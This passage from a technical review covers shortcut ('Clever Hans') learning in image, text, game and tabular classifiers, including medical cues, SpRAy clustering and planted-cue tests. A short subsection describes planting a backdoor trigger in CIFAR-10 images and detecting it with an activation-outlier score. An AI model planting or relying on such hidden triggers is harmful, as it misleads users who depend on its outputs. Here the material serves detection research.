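| Letter "L" | ResNet-18 | 75.9 | 66.6 | 75.6 | 68.9 |
| Letter "L" | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 78.0 | 74.3 |

The pasted cues lowered performance by 4 to 17 points, and the penalty recovered at most 3.5 of them. One reason may be that the team retrained only the last layers for just ten rounds. Another possible reason is that a pasted plaster can cover part of the lesion, which lowers accuracy even for a network that ignores plasters. Pasting in a neutral patch of the same size would have separated the effect of covering the lesion from the effect of relying on the plaster.

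Another correction retrained ResNet-18 with the letter cue added to the activations of every image. This raised its accuracy on the images with the pasted letter from 66.6% to 74.4%, close to its 76.1% on the original images. The letter covered just as much of the hand after the correction, so most of the earlier drop in accuracy came from how the network used the letter.

Pahde and colleagues then corrected VGG-16 for pen marks, plasters and rulers in turn, keeping the earlier penalties in place so that the network wouldn't relearn a cue. Before any correction, plasters received 45.5% of the heatmap score on images that contained them, and rulers only 24.2%. Yet pasting in a ruler lowered accuracy by 11.4 points, and pasting in a plaster lowered it by 8.6. A cue's share of the heatmap is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms accuracy. After all three corrections, accuracy on the pasted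 images had risen by 0.6 points for pen marks and about 3 for each of the other two cues, while accuracy on the original images stayed near 80%. The photographs with plasters also no longer formed a separate cluster, as one would expect if the network had stopped processing them differently from other images.

### From a cluster to a label for every image

A cluster usually contains only some of the images with a cue, but a correction works better with a complete list. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find the rest with little manual work. A concept activation vector is fitted to the images in the cluster, and all the other images are scored by $a \cdot h$, the same measure of how strongly an image shows the cue. A person inspects the images with the highest scores, corrects their labels and refits the vector, repeating these steps until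 the labels stop changing.

Suppose 300 of 3,000 photographs show a ruler and the cluster contains 60 of them. If 220 of the other 240 are among the 300 highest-scoring photographs, a person can find those 220 by looking at 300 photographs instead of 2,940.

To test the ranking, the team trained vectors on existing labels and used them to rank new images. In the third block of a ResNet50, average precision was 100% for plasters, 92% for rulers and 83% for pacemakers in chest X-rays. Precision depended heavily on the choice of layer. In VGG-16, it was 16% for pacemakers in an early layer and 87% in a later one. Vectors mostly beat the best single neuron, but one neuron in the last block of the ResNet50 reached 95% for pacemakers, more than any pacemaker vector. Some apparent errors were correct, because high-scoring photographs without a label contained a ruler or faint traces of ink.

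The study covers skin photographs, endoscopy images of the gut (HyperKvasir), chest X-rays (CheXpert) and electrocardiograms (PTB-XL), which record the heart's electrical activity. The cues showed up in different ways when the team clustered the explanations of one class at a time:

| Data and class | Cue | Result of clustering by channel scores |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, melanoma | Ruler | Separate cluster |
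| Skin, mole | Plaster | Separate cluster |
| Skin, benign keratosis | Light reflections, pen marks | Separate clusters |
| Gut, no disease | Insertion tube of the endoscope | Coherent group, but not an outlier |
| Chest, enlarged heart | Pacemaker | Separate cluster |
| Heart recording, thickened left ventricle | Noise planted in half of the recordings | Coherent group, but not an outlier |

When the map was built from pixel heatmaps, the ruler photographs were scattered across it, because a ruler can lie anywhere in the picture. The noise in the heart recordings was easy to overlook because it affected half of the class, so relying on it was normal behaviour for the classifier. Prototypes revealed this reliance, and one of them covered exactly the affected half.

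### Accuracy with and without a planted cue

For accuracy, Pahde and colleagues report only cues that they planted themselves, in between 10% and 50% of the examples of one class. They then compared clean test images with test images that all carried the cue. The last two columns show the effect of a penalty on the network's sensitivity to the concept activation vector. All values are accuracies in percent:

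| Cue | Network | Clean | With cue | Clean, corrected | With cue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, as from a microscope (melanoma) | ResNet50 | 87 | 28 | 86 | 76 |
| | Vision transformer | 81 | 27 | 81 | 31 |
| Time stamp (gut disease) | ResNet50 | 97 | 62 | 97 | 96 |
| | Vision transformer | 93 | 42 | 93 | 42 |
| Extra brightness (enlarged heart) | ResNet50 | 81 | 44 | 82 | 79 |
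| | Vision transformer | 80 | 25 | 80 | 31 |

The correction worked well for the ResNet50 but hardly at all for the transformer. On the skin photographs, a penalty on the masked region worked better for the transformer, raising its accuracy on images with the cue from 27% to 59%. This method can't be used for extra brightness, which can't be outlined with a mask.

The masks used for the penalty don't have to be exact. On endoscopy images with the cue, VGG-16 reached 95% after correction with automatically computed masks and 96% after correction with exact ones. The automatic masks for the black circle covered little of its true area because the networks responded only to its edge, but in VGG-16 they also worked about as well as exact masks.

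The noise in the heart recordings lowered overall accuracy only from 96% to 94%, but it raised the share of people without a thickened left ventricle whom the network wrongly flagged from 0% to 43%. If accuracy is averaged over the dataset's 23 conditions, a change of 43 points on one condition lowers it by 43/23 = 1.9 points, which matches the fall. The penalty reduced the false-positive rate to 9%, and projecting out the vector reduced it to 2%.

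Projection lowered VGG-16's accuracy on clean skin photographs from 85% to 42%, presumably because the vector overlapped with features needed for classification. Applying it only to images that seemed to contain the cue kept accuracy at 84%.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals, where the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

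The training data made this likely, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The positives were 408 X-rays that volunteers had collected from scientific publications and websites, and the negatives were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, so any difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. The team built a second dataset from one region of Spain, expecting fewer such differences, but networks trained on it also did much worse on outside data. Simpler models had the same problem. The problem also persisted when the team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so different definitions of the disease don't explain it.

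The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, the shoulders or the letters that mark left and right. DeGrave and colleagues read these heatmaps individually and didn't cluster them. They averaged only the X-rays themselves, and the average images from each source differed in their side markers and in the brightness of their borders. Averaging works better for X-rays than for photographs of boats because radiographers position every patient in much the same way.

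Another summary of the whole dataset came from a generative network trained to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The network changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also frequently added or removed markers and changed the borders. These changes show how the two groups of images differ, whether or not a classifier uses those differences. The classifiers reliably changed their answers for the altered images, but this can't show which of the changes mattered.

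The team therefore also edited single features. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These cues can therefore have very strong effects, but the numbers come from single examples and don't measure the typical effect.

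Testing a classifier at another hospital can miss some of the cues it relies on. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a link between these and the diagnosis may also help a classifier there. The networks kept half of their performance at the new hospitals, but DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority came from signs of the disease. In an experiment cited in *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), some networks classified COVID-19 X-rays equally well when the lungs were covered, which supports their concern.

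Other cues, such as sharpness and contrast, have no location for a heatmap to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each test for one kind of cue, and found that both sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither cue, but they could still have others, such as the position of the patient.

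### The outline of the brain

Classifiers for Alzheimer's disease can also rely on recording conditions. *All I Hear is Noise* mentions one that reached nearly 100% accuracy on speech recordings by using only the silent parts. Spurious cues are harder to identify in brain scans, because a cue introduced by image processing can overlap with a real sign of the disease.

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) examined skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes everything but the brain from a scan, in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They aligned all scans to a standard brain and put all of each person's scans in either the training set or the test set.

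The team prepared eight versions of every scan, four with the skull and four without. In each set of four, one version kept the grey values and the other three were pure black and white, each with a different brightness threshold. In the scans without the skull, the lowest threshold leaves little more than the silhouette of the brain. The middle one also shows the fluid-filled cavities inside the brain, and the highest also shows the hippocampus, a region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

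They trained up to 30 networks on each version, then tested them on the original collection and on scans from two studies at their own hospital in Graz. Average accuracy, in percent:

| Version | With skull, original | With skull, Graz | Stripped, original | Stripped, Graz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey values | 71 | 72 | 82 | 73 |
| Black and white, low threshold | 63 | 53 | 78 | 58 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 73 | 52 | 80 | 52 |
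| Black and white, high threshold | 78 | 70 | 82 | 68 |

Stripping the skull raised accuracy by more than ten points on grey scans. Removing the grey values afterwards lowered it by at most four, so a network can get most of its accuracy from shape alone. This doesn't prove that the network trained on grey scans relies on shape, because it could also use the grey values.

Tinauer and colleagues averaged the heatmaps for each version. In the stripped grey scans, most of the score lay along the edge of the brain. Their heatmaps correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with those of the black-and-white stripped versions, but at only 0.08 to 0.23 with those of the versions with a skull. Some of this similarity is unavoidable because all the stripped scans are empty outside the brain. But among the black-and-white versions, the one closest to a plain silhouette had the highest correlation, which suggests that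 the outline matters.

Spectral clustering was less informative here. Only one version, which kept the skull in the scans and used the highest threshold, produced heatmap groups that matched patients and healthy people. In one group of its patient predictions, the heatmaps placed some of the score on the skull, which the team hadn't expected.

The results from Graz are the strongest reason for caution. There, the advantage of stripping fell from more than ten points to less than one for grey scans. The team found that the stripped brains from Graz differed systematically in volume from those in the original collection, although the processing was the same. This could explain part of the drop, but not all the failures in the table, since the middle threshold did no better than chance in Graz even when the skull was still there.

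Whether the outline counts as background is a medical question. Brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease, and doctors already use brain volume to help diagnose it, so the outline of a skull-stripped brain can help identify the disease. Tinauer and colleagues still call its use a shortcut, because skull stripping creates an artificial high-contrast edge and the network neglects changes within the tissue. There is good evidence that the networks use the outline, but whether this is Clever Hans behaviour is more debatable. That depends on how much of the signal comes from shrinkage and how much from the stripping software.

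### Cues that reflect a doctor's judgement

Other medical cues are also linked to the patient's real condition. People with a pacemaker have a heart problem, so a pacemaker is reasonable evidence of an enlarged heart. But it also means a doctor has already found something, so a classifier that relies on it will be least useful for patients without a diagnosis. Rulers and pen marks appear more often beside malignant lesions, perhaps because dermatologists measure and mark the lesions that worry them. A network can then base its predictions on signs of the dermatologist's suspicion, which are missing from a photograph taken at home.

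The direction of an X-ray beam can reflect how ill a patient is. Radiographers usually send the beam through the chest from back to front, but often reverse it for patients who are too ill to stand. The reversed view may therefore predict serious disease at any hospital. It would still be a bad reason to diagnose COVID-19 in a particular patient, because many other illnesses can leave people unable to stand.

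The letter "L" on the hand X-rays works as a scale that shows the hand's real size. Hand size is related to age, but doctors often measure bone age because a child is unusually small or large, and an age estimate based on size is most likely to be wrong for these children.

Pahde and colleagues point out that an unusual cluster can also reflect a sound strategy for recognizing a rare form of a disease. Removing it without asking a specialist could therefore make the classifier worse. They found a prototype for moles that relied on red skin. A computer scientist can see the redness but can't tell whether it is a sign of a harmless lesion or a peculiarity of the dataset.

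Rare cues can matter more than their effect on accuracy suggests. If ten of 1,000 melanoma photographs contain a plaster and the network calls all ten harmless, it misses ten patients' cancers, but the share of melanomas it detects falls by at most one percentage point. This pattern becomes visible only if someone labels the plasters and counts the errors on those photographs separately.

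## The same analysis on game play, film reviews and tables

SpRAy needs only a list of attribution scores for each prediction and a way to compare two lists, so it isn't limited to photographs. Researchers have grouped explanations of moves in video games, judgements about texts and predictions from tables. These cases differ mainly in how hard it is to make the lists comparable.

### Phases of play in two Atari games

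Lapuschkin and colleagues also ran SpRAy on networks that play two Atari 2600 games, Breakout and Video Pinball. Each network receives the last four frames of the screen and estimates the long-term score that would follow each possible action. It usually plays the action with the highest estimate. LRP starts from that estimate instead of a class score, so the heatmap shows which parts of the screen contributed to the move.

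In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, because a ball above the bricks keeps scoring without help from the paddle. The team recorded about 95 seconds of play, or 931 time points. Two eigenvalues of the heatmaps were close to zero, with large gaps after them. The largest cluster covered the early game, up to about time point 300, when the wall was mostly intact. A smaller cluster began around time point 850, when the tunnel was open and the ball was above the wall.

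The analysis found three main clusters across 941 time points of Video Pinball. For about the first 30% of the recording, the network moved the ball towards a target at the top right, where four passes earn an extra ball. It then moved the ball to a target at the top left and sent it through repeatedly, for about half of the recording. This phase produced two clusters, one with the ball high and one with the ball low. The network moved the ball by nudging the table and never used the flippers, which got no score in the heatmaps.

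Clustering the raw frames instead produced many small clusters, most of them short stretches of play. Destroyed bricks don't come back, so a frame looks more like the frames just before and after it than like a similar situation half a minute later. If the team kept its usual k, each frame was linked to about seven others, and at ten time points per second, all seven could come from the same second of play. A heatmap leaves out most of what doesn't matter for the next move, so two moments with the ball in the same place can have similar heatmaps even if the wall has changed.

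Closeness in time also helps the heatmaps form clusters, though, because consecutive heatmaps are nearly identical. This makes 931 time points from one session much weaker evidence than 931 separate photographs. The team had already identified the phases by watching the games alongside the heatmaps, so the clustering only confirmed them.

The clusters are strategies, which aren't necessarily faults. Human players also dig tunnels, for example. The software allows nudging, but a real pinball machine would soon tilt and end the ball, so whether nudging counts as cheating depends on what the designers wanted. The Breakout network has an obvious fault, which the team found by watching it play. If it loses a ball late in the game, it can get stuck pressing "right" with the paddle half off the screen. Because nothing on the screen changes, the network keeps outputting the same move. It escapes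 only because the software replaces 10% of its moves with random ones.

For games, an analyst can also track known objects without clustering. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average score of an object's pixels by the average score for the whole frame and followed this ratio through training. The ball became important first, then the paddle, and the tunnel only after about 40 of 200 rounds. Plain gradients gave the tunnel no weight at any stage, so that attribution method would not have revealed the change of strategy.

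A heatmap can't establish that the network aims at the tunnel. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this claim on a different Breakout network, with three attribution methods other than LRP. In one frame, the tunnel had a high attribution score. They then mirrored the bricks from left to right in an editable version of the game, and the high score didn't follow the tunnel, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. That network, at least, hadn't learned to aim at tunnels in general. The same could be true of the network that Lapuschkin and colleagues describe, which dug its tunnel at the left edge, because they didn't try a mirrored wall. Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about game-playing networks that rested on heatmaps, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

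### Ratings written into film reviews

Two reviews can have different lengths and hardly any words in common, so their attribution scores can't be compared position by position. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, solved this by giving each word its own place in a long list. They studied BERT, a language model, which they had trained to label reviews from the film site IMDB as positive or negative with 93% accuracy. The attribution of a word is the size of the gradient at that word. For every word $j$ in BERT's vocabulary, the list contains

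$$r_j = \max_{i:\,t_i = j} s_i$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th word of the review and $s_i$ is its score. Words that don't occur get zero. They then kept only the five highest values, scaled the list to length 1 and ran k-means.

Suppose the highest scores in one review are 2 for "3", 1 for "/" and 2 for "10", and another review has the same scores but with "4" in place of "3". After scaling, each review's scores are 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and the squared distance between the reviews is (2/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.89. Both are at a squared distance of 2, the largest possible, from a review whose top words are "dull" and "boring". The rating's position in the text doesn't affect these distances.

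The team first tested the analysis on another set of film reviews, in which they had planted a rule that two special words together determined the label. One of the three clusters contained all 227 affected reviews and no others. The team then sorted 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled negative into five clusters. Four had top words such as "terrible" and "worst". The top terms in the fifth were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", because its reviews contained ratings such as "3/10".

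A text search found ratings in 245 of the 2,500 reviews. The table shows what share of the best cluster had a rating (precision), and what share of the 245 reviews it contained (recall):

| Basis for clustering | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Word attributions, gradient size | 98% | 50% |
| Word attributions, integrated gradients | 13% | 16% |
| Words weighted by their link to the predicted label | 12% | 19% |
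| Average of BERT's word vectors | 16% | 13% |
| BERT's internal summary of the review | 12% | 58% |

A random cluster would have a precision of about 10%, so the other four did little better than chance. Integrated gradients is also an attribution method, but it failed, so the result depends heavily on the choice of method.

The clustering probably worked better than its recall of 50% suggests, because the text search counts every review with a rating, whether or not BERT used it. Most of the reviews that the clustering missed had at most one digit among their five top words, which suggests that BERT relied less on the rating in those reviews.

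People had already found these ratings by reading reviews, and an earlier study had used edited reviews to show that similar models rely on them. A rating is better evidence than a copyright tag, because a reviewer who writes "3/10" is giving an opinion of the film. But a classifier that relies on ratings may be worse at judging reviews without one. Its test score would partly hide this, because at least 12% of IMDB reviews contain a rating, in both the training and test sets.

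Ebert and colleagues also examined a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia. One cluster consisted of automatically generated comments beginning "redirect talk:", which make up more than 1% of the test set and are no use for learning to detect toxicity. They then inserted the ten words with the highest average attribution in toxic comments, one at a time, into harmless comments. This raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 41 percentage points on average, compared with 31 for the ten words most strongly associated with the toxic label in the data. Most of the ten high-attribution words are insults or swear words, so some increase is reasonable.

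A more recent method, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), starts from the text instead of the attributions. A language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps the patterns associated with a label, then has a language model edit each one out of example texts without changing the meaning, and measures whether the classifier's answer shifts. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and the similar model RoBERTa on only six, so an association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it.

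Ravuru and Srivastava found no pattern that the classifier exploited in film reviews, including those from IMDB. This seems to conflict with the cluster of ratings. It may be because ratings are equally common in positive and negative reviews, so the presence of a rating isn't associated with either label. A pattern would have to separate low ratings from high ones to be associated with a label.

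### Ranking the columns of a table

In a table, each column means the same thing for every row, so attributions are directly comparable. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, use this in Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which groups predictions by how they rank the columns. GAM first drops the signs of the attributions and scales them to add up to 1. To compare two predictions, it looks for pairs of features that the two rank in opposite order:

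$$d(\pi, \sigma) = \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, \mathbb{1}\big[(\pi_i - \pi_j)(\sigma_i - \sigma_j) < 0\big], \qquad w_i = a_i b_i$$

Here $\pi_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the ranks of feature $i$ in the two predictions, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are its scaled attributions. The bracket is 1 if the order differs and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings.

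Take three loan applicants and three features:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The feature rankings for applicants 1 and 2 differ only in the order of income and debt. Each of these features has weight 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the distance is 0.18² = 0.0324. The rankings for applicants 1 and 3 differ in the order of all three pairs. The feature weights are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06, so the distance is 0.0054 + 0.0036 + 0.0054 = 0.0144.

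So a complete reversal counts as a smaller difference than a swap of the top two, because a feature that matters a lot in one prediction and little in the other gets a small weight. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the measure as a proper distance, but it breaks the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Applicants 2 and 3 are 0.0126 apart, so going from 1 to 2 by way of 3 adds up to 0.0270, less than the direct distance of 0.0324.

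The alternative offered for large datasets multiplies each weight by the squared difference in rank. It gives a distance of 0.36 between applicants 1 and 2 and 0.48 between applicants 1 and 3, which is the expected order. Both measures give a distance of zero whenever the ranking is the same, however much the attributions differ.

GAM then clusters the predictions with k-medoids, which is like k-means but uses an actual prediction as the centre of each cluster. That prediction's attributions describe the group, and the group's size shows how widely the description applies.

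To validate GAM, Ibrahim and colleagues made a dataset with two features, A and B. Only A predicted the label in one half of the data, and only B did in the other. A small network reached 99% accuracy. The attributions came from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for slightly altered copies of an input. On 2,000 test samples, GAM found a group of 953 in which A had a weight of 0.93 and a group of 1,047 in which B had a weight of 0.95. When A predicted the label in 75% of cases, the groups had 1,436 and 564 members, or 72% and 28%.

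This is an easy test, because with two features there are only two possible rankings. The result also depended on using LIME. With integrated gradients, the evenly split data gave groups of 610 and 1,390, and the group sizes varied greatly with the choice of reference input.

On a dataset of mushrooms with 23 features, the three groups that GAM found had nearly the same top features, led by odour, so a single ranking of features would have served almost as well. Ibrahim and colleagues also showed 55 credit modellers an explanation from GAM and one from an existing method that picks a few representative predictions. About a third preferred GAM, about a third preferred the other method, and the rest preferred neither.

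### One number per feature for the whole dataset

*Integrated Gradient Correlation* does without groups. In this method, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) combine the attributions of all samples into one number per feature:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{\sigma_f\, \sigma_y}\, \mathbb{E}\big[g_{ij}\,(y_i - \mu_y)\big]$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the attribution of feature $j$ in sample $i$, computed with integrated gradients, and $y_i$ is the true value for that sample. The average runs over all samples, $\mu_y$ is the mean of the true values, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true values. A feature gets a high number if it raises the prediction where the true value is high and lowers it where the true value is low. The numbers add up to the correlation between predictions and true values, so each one is a share of the model's performance.

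Suppose four samples have the true values 1, 1, −1 and −1. Feature A contributes 1, 1, −1 and −1 to the predictions, and feature B contributes 1, −1, 1 and −1. The predictions are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and their correlation with the true values is 0.71. The method assigns all of this correlation to A and none to B, although B changes the predictions just as much. The method is therefore good at showing where a model's accuracy comes from. But it can miss a cue that helps in some samples and hurts equally in others, and like any average, it doesn't show which samples rely on a feature.

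Lelièvre and Chen applied the same analysis to a network that estimates the contrast of a photograph from a scan of the viewer's brain. The correlation was 0.56. The first visual area of the cortex contributed positively and the next two areas negatively, and they interpret the negative contributions as a correction for overestimates.

### An objection to clustering on explanations alone

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *CohEx* that samples with similar explanations may have little else in common. Income might be the main factor for one loan applicant because it is high and for another because it is low. GAM drops the signs, so it could put both in one group, and nobody could then say what kind of applicant the group represents. They add that methods such as LIME test a model on altered inputs that may lie outside the group, so the explanation can reflect the model's behaviour on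 inputs that don't concern the group's members.

CohEx therefore groups samples by their features. It picks some samples as centres, assigns every other sample to the nearest one and recomputes the attributions using only the members of each group. It then moves the centres to make the attributions within each group more alike, and repeats.

On a bicycle rental prediction task, attributions differed about half as much within CohEx's groups as within those of VINE, a method that clusters on attributions alone. But CohEx's groups were less stable across repeated runs, with 44% agreement compared with 80% for VINE, on a scale where 100% means identical groups.

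The objection is good if the aim is to describe groups of customers or patients, but weaker for finding background cues, because grouping dissimilar samples often helps there, as with the tagged horse photographs.

### Fixed and free positions

CohEx also needs meaningful distances between the samples themselves. Meng and colleagues tried it on one set of images, handwritten digits, and note that comparing heatmaps makes sense there because the digits are cropped and centred. Lelièvre and Chen limit their method in a similar way. A point in their brain scans always represents the same area, while a cat can be anywhere in a photograph. Atari screens fall in between because the ball moves but the wall and the pinball targets stay in place.

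Words can also appear anywhere in a text, but a vocabulary gives each of them a fixed place in the list. The list therefore doesn't record their order, so "not good, just dull" and "not dull, just good" could get the same list. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect patterns that depend on word order, on where a word appears or on the length of a text.

Photographs have no ready-made vocabulary. The channels of a deeper layer are the nearest equivalent, but unlike words, they come without a readable meaning.

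## Tests with planted cues

A search through real data can't show which cues it missed, so researchers also plant a cue in a dataset, check that a model has learned to use it, and see whether the analysis finds the cue.

### Coloured digits

Anders and colleagues planted colours in MNIST, a set of small pictures of white handwritten digits on black. They made ten versions, in each of which they coloured about 20% of the examples of one digit and left the rest white, and trained a small network on each version. To check whether a network had learned to use the colour, they coloured every picture in a validation set. A network that treats the colour as evidence for "3" should label many other digits "3".

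They linked each heatmap to its 4 nearest neighbours, kept two eigenvectors, split the heatmaps into two clusters and computed the separability score. They didn't sum the scores across colour channels, because colour was the cue.

The coloured and white examples separated clearly for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, the network's accuracy was below 30% on coloured pictures, compared with 98% to 99% on ordinary ones, and it often labelled the coloured pictures as the affected digit. The networks for 2 and 4 had hardly learned the colour, so there was little reliance on it to detect.

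The digits 8 and 1 don't fit this pattern. The network for 8 often labelled coloured digits "8", but its separability score was close to zero, so the analysis missed a cue that the network used. The heatmaps for 1 separated cleanly, although the network mislabelled comparatively few coloured digits. This may be a false alarm, since attribution scores depend on pixel values as well as weights, and colouring a digit can change its heatmap even if the colour hardly affects the prediction. Alternatively, the network may rely on the colour, but too weakly to override the shape of another digit.

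Ten networks, one for each digit, are too few to estimate the rates of misses and false alarms reliably. Accuracy on coloured pictures is also an imperfect check, because it fell for every network, even the one for 2, whose errors didn't favour the affected digit.

### Why a backdoor is easier to find

One could look for unusual images in the network's activations and do without heatmaps. Anders and colleagues tried this with a method designed for backdoors, the triggers that attackers plant. It takes all images with one label and finds the direction $v$ in which their activations vary most. The outlier score of image $i$ is

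$$s_i = \big((a_i - \bar{a}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $a_i$ are its activations and $\bar{a}$ is the average over the label.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, with a grey patch of 3 × 3 pixels as the trigger. To imitate a Clever Hans cue, the patch was added to 25% of the aeroplane pictures. To make a backdoor, it was added to 10% of all pictures, and their labels were changed to "aeroplane". The outlier score detected the backdoor images perfectly (AUC 1.0) but did no better than chance on the Clever Hans cue (AUC about 0.5).

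Most of the backdoor images show frogs, ships or cats mislabelled as aeroplanes, so they look odd among aeroplanes. In the other dataset, the patch is on images of real aeroplanes.

The method can miss the patch when other differences between the images produce more variance. Suppose ordinary differences between aeroplane photographs have a variance of 4 along one direction of the activations, and the patch shifts the activations by 1 along another. If a quarter of the images have the patch, the variance along the second direction is only 0.25 × 0.75 × 1² ≈ 0.19. The method therefore picks the first direction, and the score does not reflect the patch. The shift would have to exceed 4.6 for the method to pick the second direction.

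The comparison shows that outliers among activations are a poor guide to Clever Hans cues, but it doesn't show that heatmaps would have done better. Anders and colleagues don't report running SpRAy on these networks, or how much the first network relied on the patch. That network was weak, with 49.1% accuracy on unpatched pictures.

### Labelling images when a group is tiny

Delzer and Bender set SpRAy a harder task than finding a cue. Many correction methods need to know which images carry it, so they used SpRAy to label every image. With two classes and a cue that is present or absent, this divides a dataset into four groups. They used five datasets:

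| Dataset | Task | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark that every photograph carries |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

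The first four datasets came in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the cue, and 98% of the other class had the opposite value. For example, nearly all smiling people had a bold watermark and nearly all others had a faint one. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values and the other was split 98% to 2%. Each 2% group had ten images, eight for training and two for validation. Follicles has 1,507 images with a natural imbalance.

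A ResNet-18 trained on the symmetric version of Squares reached 97.5% accuracy on the validation images, which contained the same correlation as the training images. On a test set with four groups of equal size, its accuracy was 51.1% overall and 1.8% in the worst group. So the network had learned to rely almost entirely on the cue.

Delzer and Bender computed attribution scores at several layers, tried several clustering algorithms and drew maps of the results with t-SNE and a similar technique, UMAP. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they outlined the clusters by hand in ViRelAy. The table shows how well the final labels picked out the small groups, with the number of correct images worked out from the percentages they report:

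| Small group | True size | Images labelled as the group | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark squares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright squares | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright squares | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 10 | No usable labels | – |
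| Blond, both versions | 10 each | No usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, healthy | 10 | No usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles, early stage but large | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| Follicles, growing but small | 114 | 145 | 92 |

(The group sizes for Follicles are doubtful, because the paper counts 459 large growing follicles in its description of the data and 660 in its results on the labels.)

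Squares was the only dataset with reliably accurate labels. On the other datasets, the labels ranged from fairly good to useless, even though the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results, so the table is closer to an upper limit than to what a blind search would typically achieve.

### Why complex cues and small groups are difficult

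Gender is a complex cue because a network can infer it from a beard, the hair, make-up or the shape of the chin, so ten photographs may produce ten different heatmaps. With the usual k, each heatmap in a class of 500 links to its nearest neighbours, about six others. Ten heatmaps can therefore form a separate piece of the graph only if nearly all their nearest neighbours are among the ten.

A watermark should be easier, as the horse photographs with copyright tags suggest. But those tags were either present or absent, while every photograph in CelebA Smiling has a watermark, with an opacity anywhere from invisible to solid. The experimenters chose 50% as the division between faint and bold, and the heatmaps need not change abruptly there. Follicle size has the same problem, since many follicles are close to the threshold.

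Other regularities can hide the planted cue. A few Camelyon17 images have a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric version all of these showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the colour cast. In CelebA Blond it often grouped photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these results as failures because the labels didn't match the planted cue, but the networks may also have relied on the bar or the background, and an analyst looking for unknown cues might have wanted to find them.

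Imbalance isn't the whole explanation. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the healthy images are split evenly between the two hospitals, yet only about 67% of their labels were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels for the ten unusual cancer images were much more accurate.

The results also depended on the choice of layer and embedding method. For Squares, attribution scores from a middle layer separated bright from dark backgrounds better than scores from the second-to-last layer, while the other datasets mostly needed a deep layer. UMAP produced sharper groups than t-SNE but also tended to split the majority into several pieces, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many strategies to expect. Heatmap readability was not a reliable guide to cluster quality, since clear heatmaps on CelebA often led to poor clusters and worse-looking heatmaps on Squares often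 led to very good ones. Good clusters seem to depend on scores that are consistent within a group and differ between groups.

### Correcting the networks with imperfect labels

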